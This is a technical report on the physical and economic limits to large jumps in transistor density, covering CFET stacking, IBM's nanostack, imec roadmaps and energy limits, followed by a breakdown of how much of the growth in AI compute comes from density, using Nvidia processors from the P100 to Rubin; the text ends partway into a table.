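Very small transistors also differ more from one another. Engineers add atoms of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. The atoms land at random, so the number in a region that should contain 10,000 typically varies by 100, or 1%. After an ordinary generation, with every length cut by 30%, the same region holds about 3,400 and the number varies by 1.7%. If every length were cut tenfold instead, the region would hold 10 and the number would vary by more than 30%.

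A chip with billions of transistors needs all of them to work within narrow limits. If their properties follow a normal distribution, about 20 in 10 billion are more than six standard deviations from the average. With a standard deviation of 1%, those transistors are at least 6% off target, which designers can allow for, but with a standard deviation of 30%, many transistors would fail to switch.

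The example is simplified, and chipmakers have changed the transistor partly to avoid this problem. Markov notes that the fin-shaped transistors introduced in the early 2010s vary less than flat ones. Such redesigns take years to develop and tend to sustain the usual pace for the next few generations.

### The cheapest number of transistors

Moore's 1965 argument about the cheapest number of components also shows why chipmakers would not have chosen much larger steps even where they were possible. A simple formula reproduces the fall and rise in cost that he described. If a chip has N components and each has a small chance f of a fatal fault, then:

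cost per working component = cost of chip ÷ (N × e^(−fN))

The cost per working component is lowest when N = 1/f, an average of one fatal fault per chip. Moore's minimum of about 50 components in 1965 would correspond to one fatal fault per 50 components. If a manufacturer doubles the number of components from this minimum without reducing the fault rate, each working component costs 36% more, and if it goes straight to ten times as many, each costs about 800 times as much. The number of components that minimizes cost can therefore rise only as fast as engineers reduce the fault rate. *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (Friedman and Hanbicki, 2021) says this competition between packing and yield set the path of Moore's law in 1965.

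The formula leaves out packaging, testing and the extra cost of printing wafers more finely. Kressel's *The end of Moore's Law?* puts the cost of a new leading-edge factory at more than $10 billion, and Soft Machines puts the cost of each EUV machine at over $100 million. Kressel, who works at the investment firm Warburg Pincus, says only products that sell in very large numbers, such as smartphones and cloud computers, can justify the most advanced chips.

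Manufacturers have to earn back what they spend on each generation before they can pay for the next. A company that skipped several generations to make one large step would have to fund many years of research without new products to sell, while its competitors released denser chips every two or three years.

Even a modest attempt to get ahead can leave a manufacturer behind its competitors. When memory chips moved from 16 to 64 kilobits around 1980, most American manufacturers tried to include techniques meant for the following generation, and unexpected problems delayed them. Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it.

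The economic reward for higher density may have shrunk since then. The magazine Asterisk, citing data from the consultancy International Business Strategies, reports that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 with the 28 nm generation and has risen since. Kressel also writes that unit costs have started to rise, though he doesn't date the change.

The 28 nm claim is disputed, and outsiders cannot easily check it because it depends on wafer costs that manufacturers rarely publish. By TSMC's count, logic density tripled between 16 nm and 7 nm, so at equal yield a logic transistor became more expensive only if the cost of a wafer more than tripled. For a whole chip, a smaller increase would be enough to raise the average cost per transistor, because memory shrinks less than logic.

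Density kept growing for about a decade after 2011, so falling cost per transistor cannot be the only reason to increase it. Customers also pay for lower power consumption and more computing in a chip of limited size. But if the claim is right, fewer products benefit from each new generation, and fewer customers share the cost of the next one.

### Eighteen times the researchers

The steady pace of Moore's law took a rapidly growing research effort. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research the industry needed to sustain it. They defined research productivity as:

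research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

They used a constant growth rate of 35% a year, which is a doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers, counting only part of the spending of conglomerates such as IBM, and divided the total by the average income of male graduates in the United States. This gives the number of graduates the money could have hired.

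The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the growth rate is assumed to be constant, research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Bloom and colleagues kept this estimate in the version they published in 2020.

The size of the fall depends on which research counts. If each company's spending counts only in proportion to its share of patents on semiconductors, the factor is 8. A broader measure gives 26. For Intel alone it is 347, but this is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the total in 1971.

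Bloom and colleagues present their result as about chip density, but they use the growth rate of the number of transistors on a chip, which rose faster than density. The factor of 18 still holds if density also grew at a steady rate, because any constant rate cancels out. If density growth slowed towards 2014, productivity fell by more than a factor of 18.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the paper, objects to the word "harder". It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s, which would make the latest chips 32 million times as dense as the first. Adding another 32 million units of density is a far bigger achievement than adding the first one, so it is no surprise that it takes more people. The comment overstates the rise in density, which doubled only 14 or 15 times between 1973 and 2013 in Burg and Ausubel's data, but its reasoning holds. Exponential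 growth is already demanding because each doubling must add twice as much density as the one before, and a leap would have to add even more at once.

By this estimate, each two-year doubling has needed about 14% more researchers than the last. If that rate continued, the next 6.6 doublings would take roughly 11 or 12 times as much research as the latest one. To make that leap in a single two-year generation, the industry would need 11 or 12 times as many researchers, all working as productively as if the work were spread over 13 years.

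That is almost certainly too low, because when many more people work on a problem at once, some duplicate each other's work, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. As a check on their results, Bloom and colleagues also assume that research output rises only as the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, which raises the multiple for a leap to about 21. They add that the penalty is probably greater when research expands quickly than when it grows over decades.

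### Did the industry's roadmap set the pace?

A different explanation is that chipmakers gained a factor of two because they planned to. For decades, the industry published shared roadmaps that set out the dimensions of future generations, the obstacles to reaching them and possible solutions. Soft Machines calls Moore's law an organising principle for the industry and its supply chain, and therefore a "self-fulfilling prophecy", a phrase Friedman and Hanbicki also use.

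A shared schedule plausibly makes a twofold gain easier and a tenfold gain harder, because a chipmaker cannot introduce a new generation alone. It needs lithography machines, masks, resists, inspection tools and design software that all work at the new dimensions. imec's account of the preparations for the 0.55-aperture machines describes work on all of these except the software, much of it with outside suppliers. If every supplier prepares for a 30% reduction in length, a chipmaker that wants a 70% reduction will find little suitable equipment to buy.

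But the timing counts against the roadmap as the main cause. The 33-month doubling that Burg and Ausubel found began in about 1973. Moore later said he did not think anyone had planned their business around his 1975 forecast. Chipmakers seem to have adopted Moore's law as a schedule only in the 1980s, when density was already growing at its long-run rate.

Plans have also failed when they were too ambitious. Markov recalls that the industry's consensus forecast was 10 GHz processors in the 45 nm generation, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. Intel planned a larger density gain for 10 nm and delivered it years late. These cases suggest that a roadmap can do little more than coordinate work that is already feasible.

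Competition is another reason to doubt that a shared plan held density back. A company able to make chips ten times as dense at a reasonable cost could have taken much of the market from its rivals, so each had a strong reason to get ahead of the schedule. Friedman and Hanbicki argue that Moore's law has narrowed researchers' imagination, with the industry concentrating too much on density and too little on other ways to improve computing. If they are right, the roadmap probably made density grow faster.

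The roadmap influences the size of each step more than the pace of progress. The factor of two is partly a convention about when to declare a new generation, because a generation's gain is the yearly rate of progress compounded over the years between generations. At a doubling every 33 months, an industry that introduced one generation per decade would gain about 12-fold each time and pass the weaker test for a leap, without progressing any faster. Chipmakers chose shorter intervals because they faced competition and needed revenue, and their shared plans kept those intervals regular.

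The convention has weakened as progress has slowed. TSMC plans to start producing A14, a successor to its 2 nm process, in 2028, three years after 2 nm. The company promises a little over 20% more logic density, although the name change from 2 nm to 1.4 nm still suggests a doubling.

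## How much room is left, and could a new kind of transistor bring a leap?

A hundredfold increase in density on a flat silicon chip would leave each transistor an area only about 70 atoms in size, too small for anything that works like today's transistors. Stacking transistors avoids this limit, but chipmakers plan to do it slowly. The dimensions on imec's roadmap imply that logic density will rise about 3.2-fold between 2025 and 2038, or 9–10% a year. A stack of a hundred layers would also have severe problems with cost, yield and above all heat.

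### The limit on a flat chip

A hundredfold leap on a flat chip would cut the gate pitch from today's 48 nm to 4.8 nm and the metal pitch from 22 nm to 2.2 nm. The atoms in a silicon crystal form a pattern that repeats every 0.54 nm, so the new gate pitch would span about nine repeats and the metal pitch about four. A wire and the insulation between it and the next wire would have to fit in that width of four repeats.

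The minimum footprint would shrink from 1,056 to about 10.6 square nanometres. A silicon surface has roughly 6.8 atoms per square nanometre, so each footprint would cover about 70 surface atoms, compared with about 7,000 today. The gate, its insulating spacers and the electrical contacts would all have to fit in that area.

The gate is especially hard to shrink because it has to stop the current when the transistor is off. If the channel under it is only a few nanometres long, electrons tunnel through. Transistors labelled "7 nm" have 15 nm gates. imec's *The Si-based logic scaling roadmap* discusses channels shorter than 10 nm for the A2 generation, which Always Be Curious dates to around 2041. A gate pitch of 4.8 nm would be about half the length of a 10 nm channel.

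Even under very generous assumptions, density would not rise a hundredfold. Suppose that gates were 10 nm long and that spacers and contacts took up no room, so gates repeated every 10 nm. Suppose also that wires repeated every 12 nm, the most optimistic figure on imec's roadmap for 2038. The footprint would then be 120 square nanometres, 8.8 times smaller than today's. A hundredfold gain with the same gates would require wires to repeat every 1.1 nm, or two repeats of the crystal.

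Better layout could add to this, because each transistor in "2 nm" logic takes up the area of three to four minimum footprints. Eliminating all of that overhead too would bring the total gain to at most about 33-fold. A tenfold gain is within this bound, but no real process could meet the bound's assumptions. Engineers could also stand the channel upright so that its length no longer took up surface area, though the transistor would still need contacts and wires.

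### How stacked transistors work

Logic gates need two complementary types of transistor. In n-type transistors, electrons carry the current. In p-type transistors, the carriers are "holes", places where an electron is missing. On today's chips the two types lie side by side, and the gap between them has become difficult to narrow. "We are running out of tricks," an IBM research manager says in IBM's *What is a nanostack?*

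A CFET, or complementary field-effect transistor, stacks an n-type and a p-type transistor one on top of the other. Both are nanosheet transistors, in which the gate wraps around several thin horizontal sheets of silicon. Manufacturers already use this design at "2 nm". Always Be Curious describes two ways to build the pair. Engineers can make both transistors on a single wafer, or make the n-type and p-type layers on separate wafers and bond them together. Bonding makes it easier to choose a different material for each type, but the wafers have to line up almost perfectly.

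The power lines would probably have to move too. They now usually run through the wiring above the transistors, where they take space from the signal wires. Intel and others have begun to route power through the back of the chip instead. According to TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026), imec appears to regard this as a prerequisite for CFET.

Stacking two transistors could at best double density, and the gain will probably be smaller. Intel's experiments reduced the area of logic circuits by 30–50%, which raises density 1.4- to 2-fold. The vertical connections between the upper and lower transistors take up part of the area saved. eeNews Europe reports that an imec design in which two rows of transistors share these connections cuts the height of a logic cell from 4 metal pitches to 3.5.

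Memory could shrink more than it has in recent generations. TSMC has not managed to shrink its SRAM cell since 2020. In imec's design, SRAM cells take up over 40% less area than cells made with the flat transistors planned for 2028, so more than 1.7 times as many would fit in the same space.

Heat already constrains these plans. Imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports that smaller cells need narrower sheets, which carry less current, while unwanted capacitance grows. Imec's engineers are looking for ways to maintain circuit speed without exceeding a set power per unit area.

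Working CFET circuits still have few transistors. TrendForce cites a TSMC demonstration of a ring oscillator with about 1,000 transistors. A ring oscillator is a loop of simple gates that engineers use to measure switching speed.

Huawei already uses a different kind of stacking in a phone, according to 快科技's Chinese trade report *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026). The company stacks blocks of logic instead of the two transistors within a gate. It claims that its Kirin 9050 Pro processor has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, a gain of 53.5%. If the figure is right, even this extra tier of circuits raised density only about 1.5-fold.

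### The roadmaps

imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, presented the institute's latest roadmap in May 2026. Its generation names count in angstroms, or tenths of a nanometre, so A14 stands for "1.4 nm". The roadmap also gives dimensions for each generation. The cell height for A10 comes from *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041*, a post on a small German blog, and is less certain than the others.

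Gate pitch multiplied by cell height gives the area of a slice of logic one gate pitch wide. If the number of slices per cell stays the same, density is inversely proportional to this area.

| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch, nm | Cell height, nm | Area of slice, nm² | Gain over previous row | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | 2025 | 48 | 132 | 6,336 | – | Always Be Curious |
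| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 5,175 | 1.22 | TrendForce |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 4,116 | 1.26 | *Imecs Chip-Roadmap bis 2041* |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2,688 | 1.53 over two generations | TrendForce |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 1,950 | 1.38 | TrendForce |

The area shrinks 3.2-fold over the 13 years from 2025 to 2038, so density grows about 9.5% a year and doubles every seven to eight years. At the long-run doubling time of 33 months, density would grow about 26-fold in the same period. The gate pitch barely changes, so nearly all of the gain comes from shorter cells, which stacking makes possible.

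TSMC's plans for the next few years are similar. Its A14 process should have 23% more logic density than N2P, and according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026), A13 should bring the total gain to 30% a year later. Counting from the start of "2 nm" production in 2025, either figure implies that density would double about every ten years.

Even this pace may be optimistic, because imec has been moving its dates back. Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva* notes that a slide from about a year earlier put the A3 generation in 2035. Another imec chart, described by Wccftech, puts A3 in 2040, which would lower the growth rate to about 8% a year. In mid-2026, imec expected CFETs to arrive with A7 in about 2033. By November, according to 快科技, Vandenameele was saying that they would not be used commercially until the A5 generation in 2036.

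Manufacturers have other options for A7. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* describes one, which imec calls CMOS 2.0. It would split a processor into tiers, make each with the process that suits it best, and bond them together. One tier might hold dense logic and another memory. Some versions would stack two tiers of logic, which could nearly double the number of transistors per unit area without a CFET.

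Such forecasts have been wrong before. According to Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), the industry predicted in its 2015 roadmap that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical by 2021, and that manufacturers would then increase density by building upwards. But the minimum footprint kept shrinking, though slowly, and stacked logic transistors are still in the laboratory.

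The IEEE's international device roadmap, its successor, is of little help for the 2030s. 大原 wrote in *FinFETを超えるGAA構造の威力！ Samsung推進のMBCFETが実現する高性能チップの未来* (January 2026) that the roadmap's 2024 edition was still unfinished and that few people in the industry consulted it. imec's roadmap probably carries more weight because the large chipmakers work with imec, but it is a research plan, and no manufacturer has announced a date for producing CFETs in volume.

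### Did IBM shatter Moore's law?

In June 2026 IBM announced a research chip with stacked transistors, a design it calls a nanostack. HotHardware's *IBM Just Shattered Moore's Law With Sub-1 Nanometer Chips* reports that the chip has nearly twice the density of IBM's 2021 research chip, a more modest advance than the headline suggests.

A doubling in five years is slower than Moore's law. If density had doubled every two years, it would have risen 5.7-fold in that time, and at the 33-month average it would have risen 3.5-fold. The chip is also not close to production. Verdict reports that IBM thinks the technology could reach production within five years, while Jacobs reports in *IBM unveils sub-1-nanometer chip architecture that stacks 100 billion transistors* that IBM expects this "within the next decade, possibly sooner". If manufacturers start in 2031, six years after "2 nm", the doubling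 time will be about six years.

IBM builds the nanostack from two wafers. *工程师在一枚微芯片上集成千亿晶体管* (李, 2026) explains that engineers cannot deposit a second layer of transistors directly on top, because the process would damage the first. Instead, they bond a second wafer on top, with a very thin, even layer of insulation in between, and etch the upper transistors into that wafer. They have to move the chip between supporting wafers several times. James Rondinelli, a materials scientist at Northwestern University, said the alignment could not be off by more than one or two nanometres.

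Each transistor has three silicon sheets about 5 nm thick and 9 nm apart, according to Jacobs. The upper transistors are offset from the lower ones like bricks in a wall, which makes them easier to connect. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* describes the transistors as 0.7 nm wide and only later explains that the figure is a label. 李 puts the smallest features at 14 to 20 nm, about the same as in the best commercial chips.

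IBM claims nearly 100 billion transistors on a chip "the size of a fingernail" but gives no area, so the density depends on the area assumed. 李 says one square centimetre, which would mean 1,000 million transistors per square millimetre. But IBM also described its 2021 chip, with 50 billion transistors, as the size of a fingernail, and told AnandTech at the time that it meant 150 square millimetres. If IBM means the same area now, the density has risen from 333 million transistors per square millimetre in 2021 to about 667 million.

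The larger area is more plausible. It gives the 2021 chip a density close to the 313 million transistors per square millimetre that TechInsights estimates for TSMC's "2 nm" process, while the smaller area would make the chip 60% denser than that process. If the larger area is right, IBM's new chip also has about the density that imec's dimensions imply for the mid-2030s (2.4 times today's 250 to 313 million). So the nanostack seems to offer roughly the density the industry already expected, and it could arrive a few years early if IBM's schedule holds.

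IBM has demonstrated a working inverter, according to Verdict, not a processor with 100 billion transistors. An inverter has only two transistors and turns a 1 into a 0 or the reverse. The advertised 50% gain in performance and 70% saving in energy are projections. HotHardware notes that IBM has often announced technologies that proved hard or uneconomical to manufacture. IBM does not make such chips in volume itself and had not named a manufacturing partner.

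The memory result may be more important. IBM reports a 40% improvement in SRAM, but descriptions differ on whether cells take up 40% less area (a 1.7-fold gain in density) or a chip can hold 40% more memory (a 1.4-fold gain). Either would be the largest step in about a decade, by IBM's account.

IBM says mass-producing the design will require bonding layers that conduct heat better, cleaner processing of the wafer's back and edge, ways to inspect buried structures, and design software for stacked circuits. The design also needs ASML's newest lithography machines to print wires with a pitch of 16 nm in one exposure.

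### What a hundred layers would take

If stacking two layers of transistors nearly doubles density, stacking a hundred could in principle bring a leap. Huiming Bu, who leads IBM's semiconductor research, said engineers could stack more than two layers once they develop the supporting technology.

Cost is an immediate obstacle. Flash manufacturers can etch holes through many layers at once, but each layer of logic needs its own patterns, so a hundred bonded layers would need about a hundred processed wafers. At $20,000 each, roughly the upper limit of Jones's estimate for "3 nm", the wafers alone would cost $2 million per stack. Each transistor would cost at least as much as on a flat chip, so density would rise without the fall in cost per transistor that has usually made such gains affordable. Building the layers one after another on a single wafer would save silicon, but at one month per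 layer, a hundred layers would take more than eight years.

Yield would also have to improve greatly. For 90% of 100-layer stacks to work without spare circuits, each layer and its bond would have to succeed 99.9% of the time. Manufacturers can test small chips and stack only the good ones, but when they bond whole wafers, some good chips end up on top of bad ones. Misalignment can also accumulate. If each layer is aligned to the one below with a random error of 1 nm, the hundredth will typically be about 10 nm out of line with the first, which is more than half the pitch of IBM's finest wires.

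Heat is probably the hardest problem. Shrinking a transistor reduces its capacitance and so the energy it uses, but stacking full-sized transistors does not. At the same voltage and clock speed, a hundred layers would give off a hundred times as much heat per unit of chip area as one layer. A one-square-centimetre processor that uses 100 watts would then use 10,000 watts, more power per unit area than the surface of the Sun radiates.

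The heat from the upper layers also has to pass through all the layers below to reach the cooler. Suppose n layers each produce heat q, and each layer resists its flow by the same amount R. The bottom layer carries the heat of all n layers, the next carries that of n − 1, and so on, so the hottest layer is warmer than the cooler by:

temperature difference = q × R × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

For two layers this comes to 3qR and for a hundred to 5,050qR, about 1,700 times as much. A temperature difference of one degree in the two-layer stack would become about 1,700 degrees in the hundred-layer one, enough to melt silicon. Bu says taller stacks would need dedicated channels to carry heat out. These would help a great deal but would take up space that could otherwise hold transistors or wires.

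Designers could instead keep most layers idle at any moment. This suits memory, where only a few cells are active at once, but works less well for AI processors, which are useful because they do many calculations in parallel.

A tenfold step would be less extreme, but it would still need about ten layers in one generation, and the temperature difference between the hottest layer and the cooling device would be 18 times as large as with two layers. imec's plans to 2041 include no such step for logic.

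### Channels a few atoms thick

Two-dimensional materials are the main candidates to replace silicon in the channel. When engineers shorten a channel, they also have to thin it, or current leaks through the part farthest from the gate. But charge moves much less freely in very thin silicon, so the transistor delivers less current when it is on. This problem is smaller in two-dimensional semiconductors, which form crystals in separate layers, each less than a nanometre thick.

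In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC used standard production tools to make both n-type and p-type transistors from such materials on a full-sized 300 mm wafer. The transistors had 28 nm gates and a 50 nm pitch. The journalist Luke James (2026) reports in *Post-silicon era gets closer* that 94% of the devices worked. This is an advance for a technology that has mostly existed as individual laboratory devices.

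But it is not yet an advance in density, since the gate pitch of "2 nm" silicon is already 48 nm. The share of working devices is also far below what a processor needs, since a chip like Apple's A14 has 11.8 billion transistors. If each transistor works 94% of the time and a circuit has no spares, half of all circuits with 11 transistors will fail. With 100 transistors, only one circuit in 500 will work.

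Even a perfect two-dimensional channel would remove only one of the limits on density. If it allowed engineers to cut the gate length from 15 to 5 nm in a process with a 42 nm gate pitch, and the contacts and spacers stayed the same, the pitch would fall to 32 nm. Density would rise 1.3-fold, which is an ordinary generation's gain. imec does not expect to use two-dimensional materials until around 2041. They would mainly allow stacked transistors to keep shrinking after silicon stops working well.

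### Building atom by atom

The most radical proposal is to place atoms individually. Researchers have been able to do this since 1989, when IBM scientists used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2012 a group led from the University of New South Wales made a transistor whose working part was a single phosphorus atom in silicon. They used a microscope tip to remove hydrogen atoms from a chosen spot on the surface, let a phosphorus compound stick there, and grew more silicon on top.

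The result shows that a transistor can have an atom-sized working part, but not that such transistors could replace those in a processor. The device operated only close to absolute zero, and its electrodes took up much more space than the atom. Precise placement would remove the random variation between very small transistors but would not stop electrons from tunnelling through a short barrier.

Speed is another obstacle. Suppose a tip could place one atom per second and each transistor needed only one placed atom, though a real transistor would need many more. One tip would take about 370 years to make a chip with 11.8 billion transistors. A million tips working in parallel would take just over three hours, but they would still need almost four months for a wafer with 10 trillion transistors.

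Advocates of molecular manufacturing, above all the engineer Eric Drexler, proposed to solve this with enormous numbers of molecular machines, some of which could build more machines. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that such a machine's "fingers" would be too large to control every atom in a reaction, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that the machines could bring reactive molecules together in the right positions without gripping single atoms. He cited the ribosome, which builds proteins in living cells, as proof that molecular machines can make precise products.

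The ribosome is good evidence that molecular assembly is possible, but it works in water and makes proteins, not semiconductor circuits. No one has built a general-purpose assembler, so there is no production method to extrapolate from. If someone did build one, a leap in density would become much more plausible, because the cost and speed of today's factories would no longer be a guide.

### Space is less scarce than energy

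There is a great deal of space left in three dimensions. If a transistor with all its wiring fitted into a cube 10 nm on a side, a slab one micrometre thick would hold a trillion of them per square millimetre, 3,000 to 4,000 times the density of today's best logic. But the transistors would be useful for computing only if they could switch without overheating, so the energy used by each operation matters as much as the space.

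Conventional logic constantly erases information, and physics sets a minimum on the energy this takes. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle use less, but no one has turned it into a competitive processor.

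A practical switch needs much more energy than Landauer's minimum, because random thermal motion would otherwise flip it. In a simple model, the chance of an error is e^(−E/kT), where E is the energy barrier that holds the bit in place. Ten billion transistors that each switch a billion times per second perform 10¹⁹ operations per second. To limit errors to one every ten seconds, E has to be about 46kT, or 66 times Landauer's minimum. Each signal also needs energy to charge the wire that carries it.

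In his review, Markov warns against reading too much into such fundamental limits. He distinguishes loose limits, which are far from anything engineers can build, from tight ones, which restrict real designs. Landauer's minimum is a loose limit for today's chips, and the supply voltage is a much tighter one. Lowering it from today's typical 0.7 volts to Markov's minimum of 0.2 volts would cut switching energy about 12-fold but make circuits much slower.

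*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient processors could become with present chip technology, by adding up the energy needed to switch transistors, charge wires and make up for leakage. Its central estimate is that processors could perform about 200 times as many operations per joule as those of the time. The estimate combines several uncertain quantities, so the true limit could be well above or below it.

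The remaining factor of 200 in efficiency is 7.6 doublings. A hundredfold leap in density that also delivered a hundred times as much computing from the same power would need 6.6 of them. Engineers would have to achieve nearly all the remaining efficiency gains in a single generation, as well as solve the manufacturing problem. Without those efficiency gains, most of the new transistors would probably be best used for memory.

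## How much of the growth in AI computing comes from transistor density?

Transistor density explains about a seventh of the growth in training compute since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a leading AI model, grew about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2024, while Nvidia's AI processors became roughly ten times as dense. The rest of the growth came from circuits built for AI arithmetic, shorter number formats, larger processors and, above all, the use of more processors. A hundredfold leap in density would equal a little under three years of growth if developers got its full benefit, but limits on power and memory would probably reduce that to six to eighteen months.

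### From the P100 to Rubin

Nvidia's data-centre processors provide a fairly consistent record of density in AI chips. The table follows them from the P100 of 2016 to Rubin, the newest in 2026. Speeds are in trillions of FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. They are for 16-bit numbers and exclude the extra speed that Nvidia advertises for skipping zeros.

The transistor counts and areas up to the H100 come from Nvidia (2017) and the trade site Wccftech, and the H100's speed comes from slides by Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist. The B200 and Rubin each join two large chips in one package. Nvidia lists their transistor counts but not their areas, so the table uses an assumed 820 square millimetres per chip, about the size of the three previous processors. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) puts Rubin's 16-bit speed at 1.6 times its predecessor's,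 which implies about 2,500 trillion FLOP/s for the B200.

| Processor | Process | Transistors, billions | Area, mm² | Density, millions per mm² | 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Power, watts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 25 | 21 | 300 | Nvidia |
| V100 (2017) | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 26 | 125 | 300 | Nvidia |
| A100 (2020) | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 66 | 312 | 400 | Wccftech; Nvidia |
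| H100 (2022) | 5 nm | 80 | 814 | 98 | about 1,000 | 700 | Wccftech; Dally |
| B200 (2024) | 4 nm | 208 | 1,640 (assumed) | about 127 | about 2,500 | 1,000–1,400 | Nvidia; Chu and colleagues |
| Rubin (2026) | 3 nm | 336 | 1,640 (assumed) | about 205 | 4,000 | up to 2,300 | Nvidia; Chu and colleagues |

Over these ten years density rose about eightfold, which is a doubling every 3.3 years, while speed rose about 190-fold. The growth in speed breaks down as follows:

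190 ≈ 8.2 (density) × 2.7 (area) × 8.6 (speed per transistor)

Density rose most from the V100 to the A100, by a factor of 2.5. Nvidia skipped TSMC's 10 nm process for this series. TSMC's minimum transistor footprint shrank 2.7-fold between its 16 nm and 7 nm processes, so the processors' density rose by about as much as the process change allowed.

The density estimate for Rubin is probably too high. It implies a 1.6-fold gain over the B200, as much as TSMC advertised for logic alone, although memory cells barely shrank. Rubin's designers also moved some of its external connections onto small separate chips. If Nvidia's count of 336 billion transistors includes those chips, the assumed area is too small.

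### Why the V100 was six times as fast as the P100

Chips can get much faster with almost no increase in transistor density. The V100's peak speed on 16-bit matrices was 5.9 times the P100's. TSMC sold the V100's process as "12 nm" and the P100's as "16 nm", but density rose only 3%, from 25.1 to 25.9 million transistors per square millimetre. The V100 had 38% more transistors, nearly all because it was a larger chip, and both chips used 300 watts.

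Nvidia achieved this by dedicating circuits to one operation. A neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The P100 did this with general-purpose arithmetic units that each handled a multiplication and an addition at a time, or two pairs of them with 16-bit numbers. The V100 added 640 "tensor cores". In each clock cycle, a tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The two peak speeds follow from the number of units and the clock frequency:

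P100: 3,584 units × 4 operations × 1.48 billion cycles per second = 21 trillion FLOP/s

V100: 640 tensor cores × 128 operations × 1.53 billion cycles per second = 125 trillion FLOP/s

Work that could not use the tensor cores gained much less. Peak speed on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rose only 1.5-fold, roughly in line with the number of transistors. The twelvefold gain Nvidia advertised for training compares the V100's tensor cores with 32-bit arithmetic on the P100. Nvidia's matrix multiplication tests, which made the same comparison, showed a gain of just over ninefold.

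Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between processor and memory, also grew less than computing speed. Nvidia's *Volta Architecture* (2018) gives a peak of 720 gigabytes per second for the P100 and 900 for the V100. Better control of the memory raised the share that programs could use from 76% to 95%, so usable bandwidth grew about 1.5-fold. To keep its tensor cores fully busy, the V100 therefore had to perform almost five times as many operations as the P100 on each byte it fetched.

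### Other ways to make a chip faster

Using shorter numbers has contributed more than any other change. Dally (2026) explains in a talk, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, that a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 1,024 combinations and multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 256, so halving the length cuts the work roughly fourfold. It also halves the memory each number takes up. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well because they add up many small contributions.

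Nvidia's chips can now use 4-bit numbers, which have only 16 possible values. To make them usable, Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each small group of numbers a shared scale factor. Dally says this scaling, together with a careful choice of which extreme values to cut off, makes the format about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit one. Rubin performs 4,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 17,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 35,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers when training. Its 16-bit speed is 190 times the P100's, but comparing its 4-bit speed with the P100's 16-bit speed gives a 1,650-fold gain.

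Matrix units save energy as well as time because they do many operations per instruction, and each instruction uses energy before any arithmetic begins. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, puts the energy for fetching and decoding an instruction and its data at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), on an older process that he uses as a common reference. An instruction that does two operations, one multiplication and one addition, uses only 1.5 picojoules more for the arithmetic. The V100's matrix instruction has the same 30-picojoule overhead but performs 128 operations for another 110 picojoules. The energy per operation therefore falls 14-fold, from about 16 picojoules to 1.1.

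Skipping zeros has sped up AI computing less than advertised. Starting with the A100, Nvidia's processors could double their speed if two numbers in every group of four were zero. Chu and colleagues write that programmers "basically ignored" the feature, because forcing half the numbers to zero made models less accurate. On Rubin, the numbers to drop are selected while the model is running, which Nvidia claims allows up to 50,000 trillion operations per second. The company also says most models need no changes to use this, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). Chu and colleagues report that many engineers remain sceptical.

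Stacked memory has kept the processors supplied with data. Since the P100, Nvidia has put stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, where many short wires can carry data in parallel. Bandwidth has since grown about 30-fold, to the 22 terabytes per second Nvidia gave for Rubin in July 2026, though the company's product page lists only 19.2. Chu and colleagues had expected the first Rubin processors to fall short of 22 because memory manufacturers were struggling to reach the speed Nvidia had asked for.

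Joining chips gets around the limit on how large a pattern a lithography machine can print at once. Each of the B200's two chips is about as large as that limit allows, and a link between them carries 10 terabytes per second, so software can treat them as one processor. Using two chips doubles the number of transistors in the processor without making the transistors smaller.

### Dally's breakdown

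Dally has estimated how much each of these changes contributed to the speed of a single Nvidia processor. Nvidia's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a set of conference slides, covers a thousandfold gain in ten years. His 2024 slides extend this to the B200 and a 5,000-fold gain in twelve years, and he repeated the 2024 figures in his 2026 talk. Because the factors multiply, the last column gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold gain counts as a third of a thousandfold one.

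| Source of speed | Gain in the 2023 account | Gain in the 2024 account | Share of the 2024 total |
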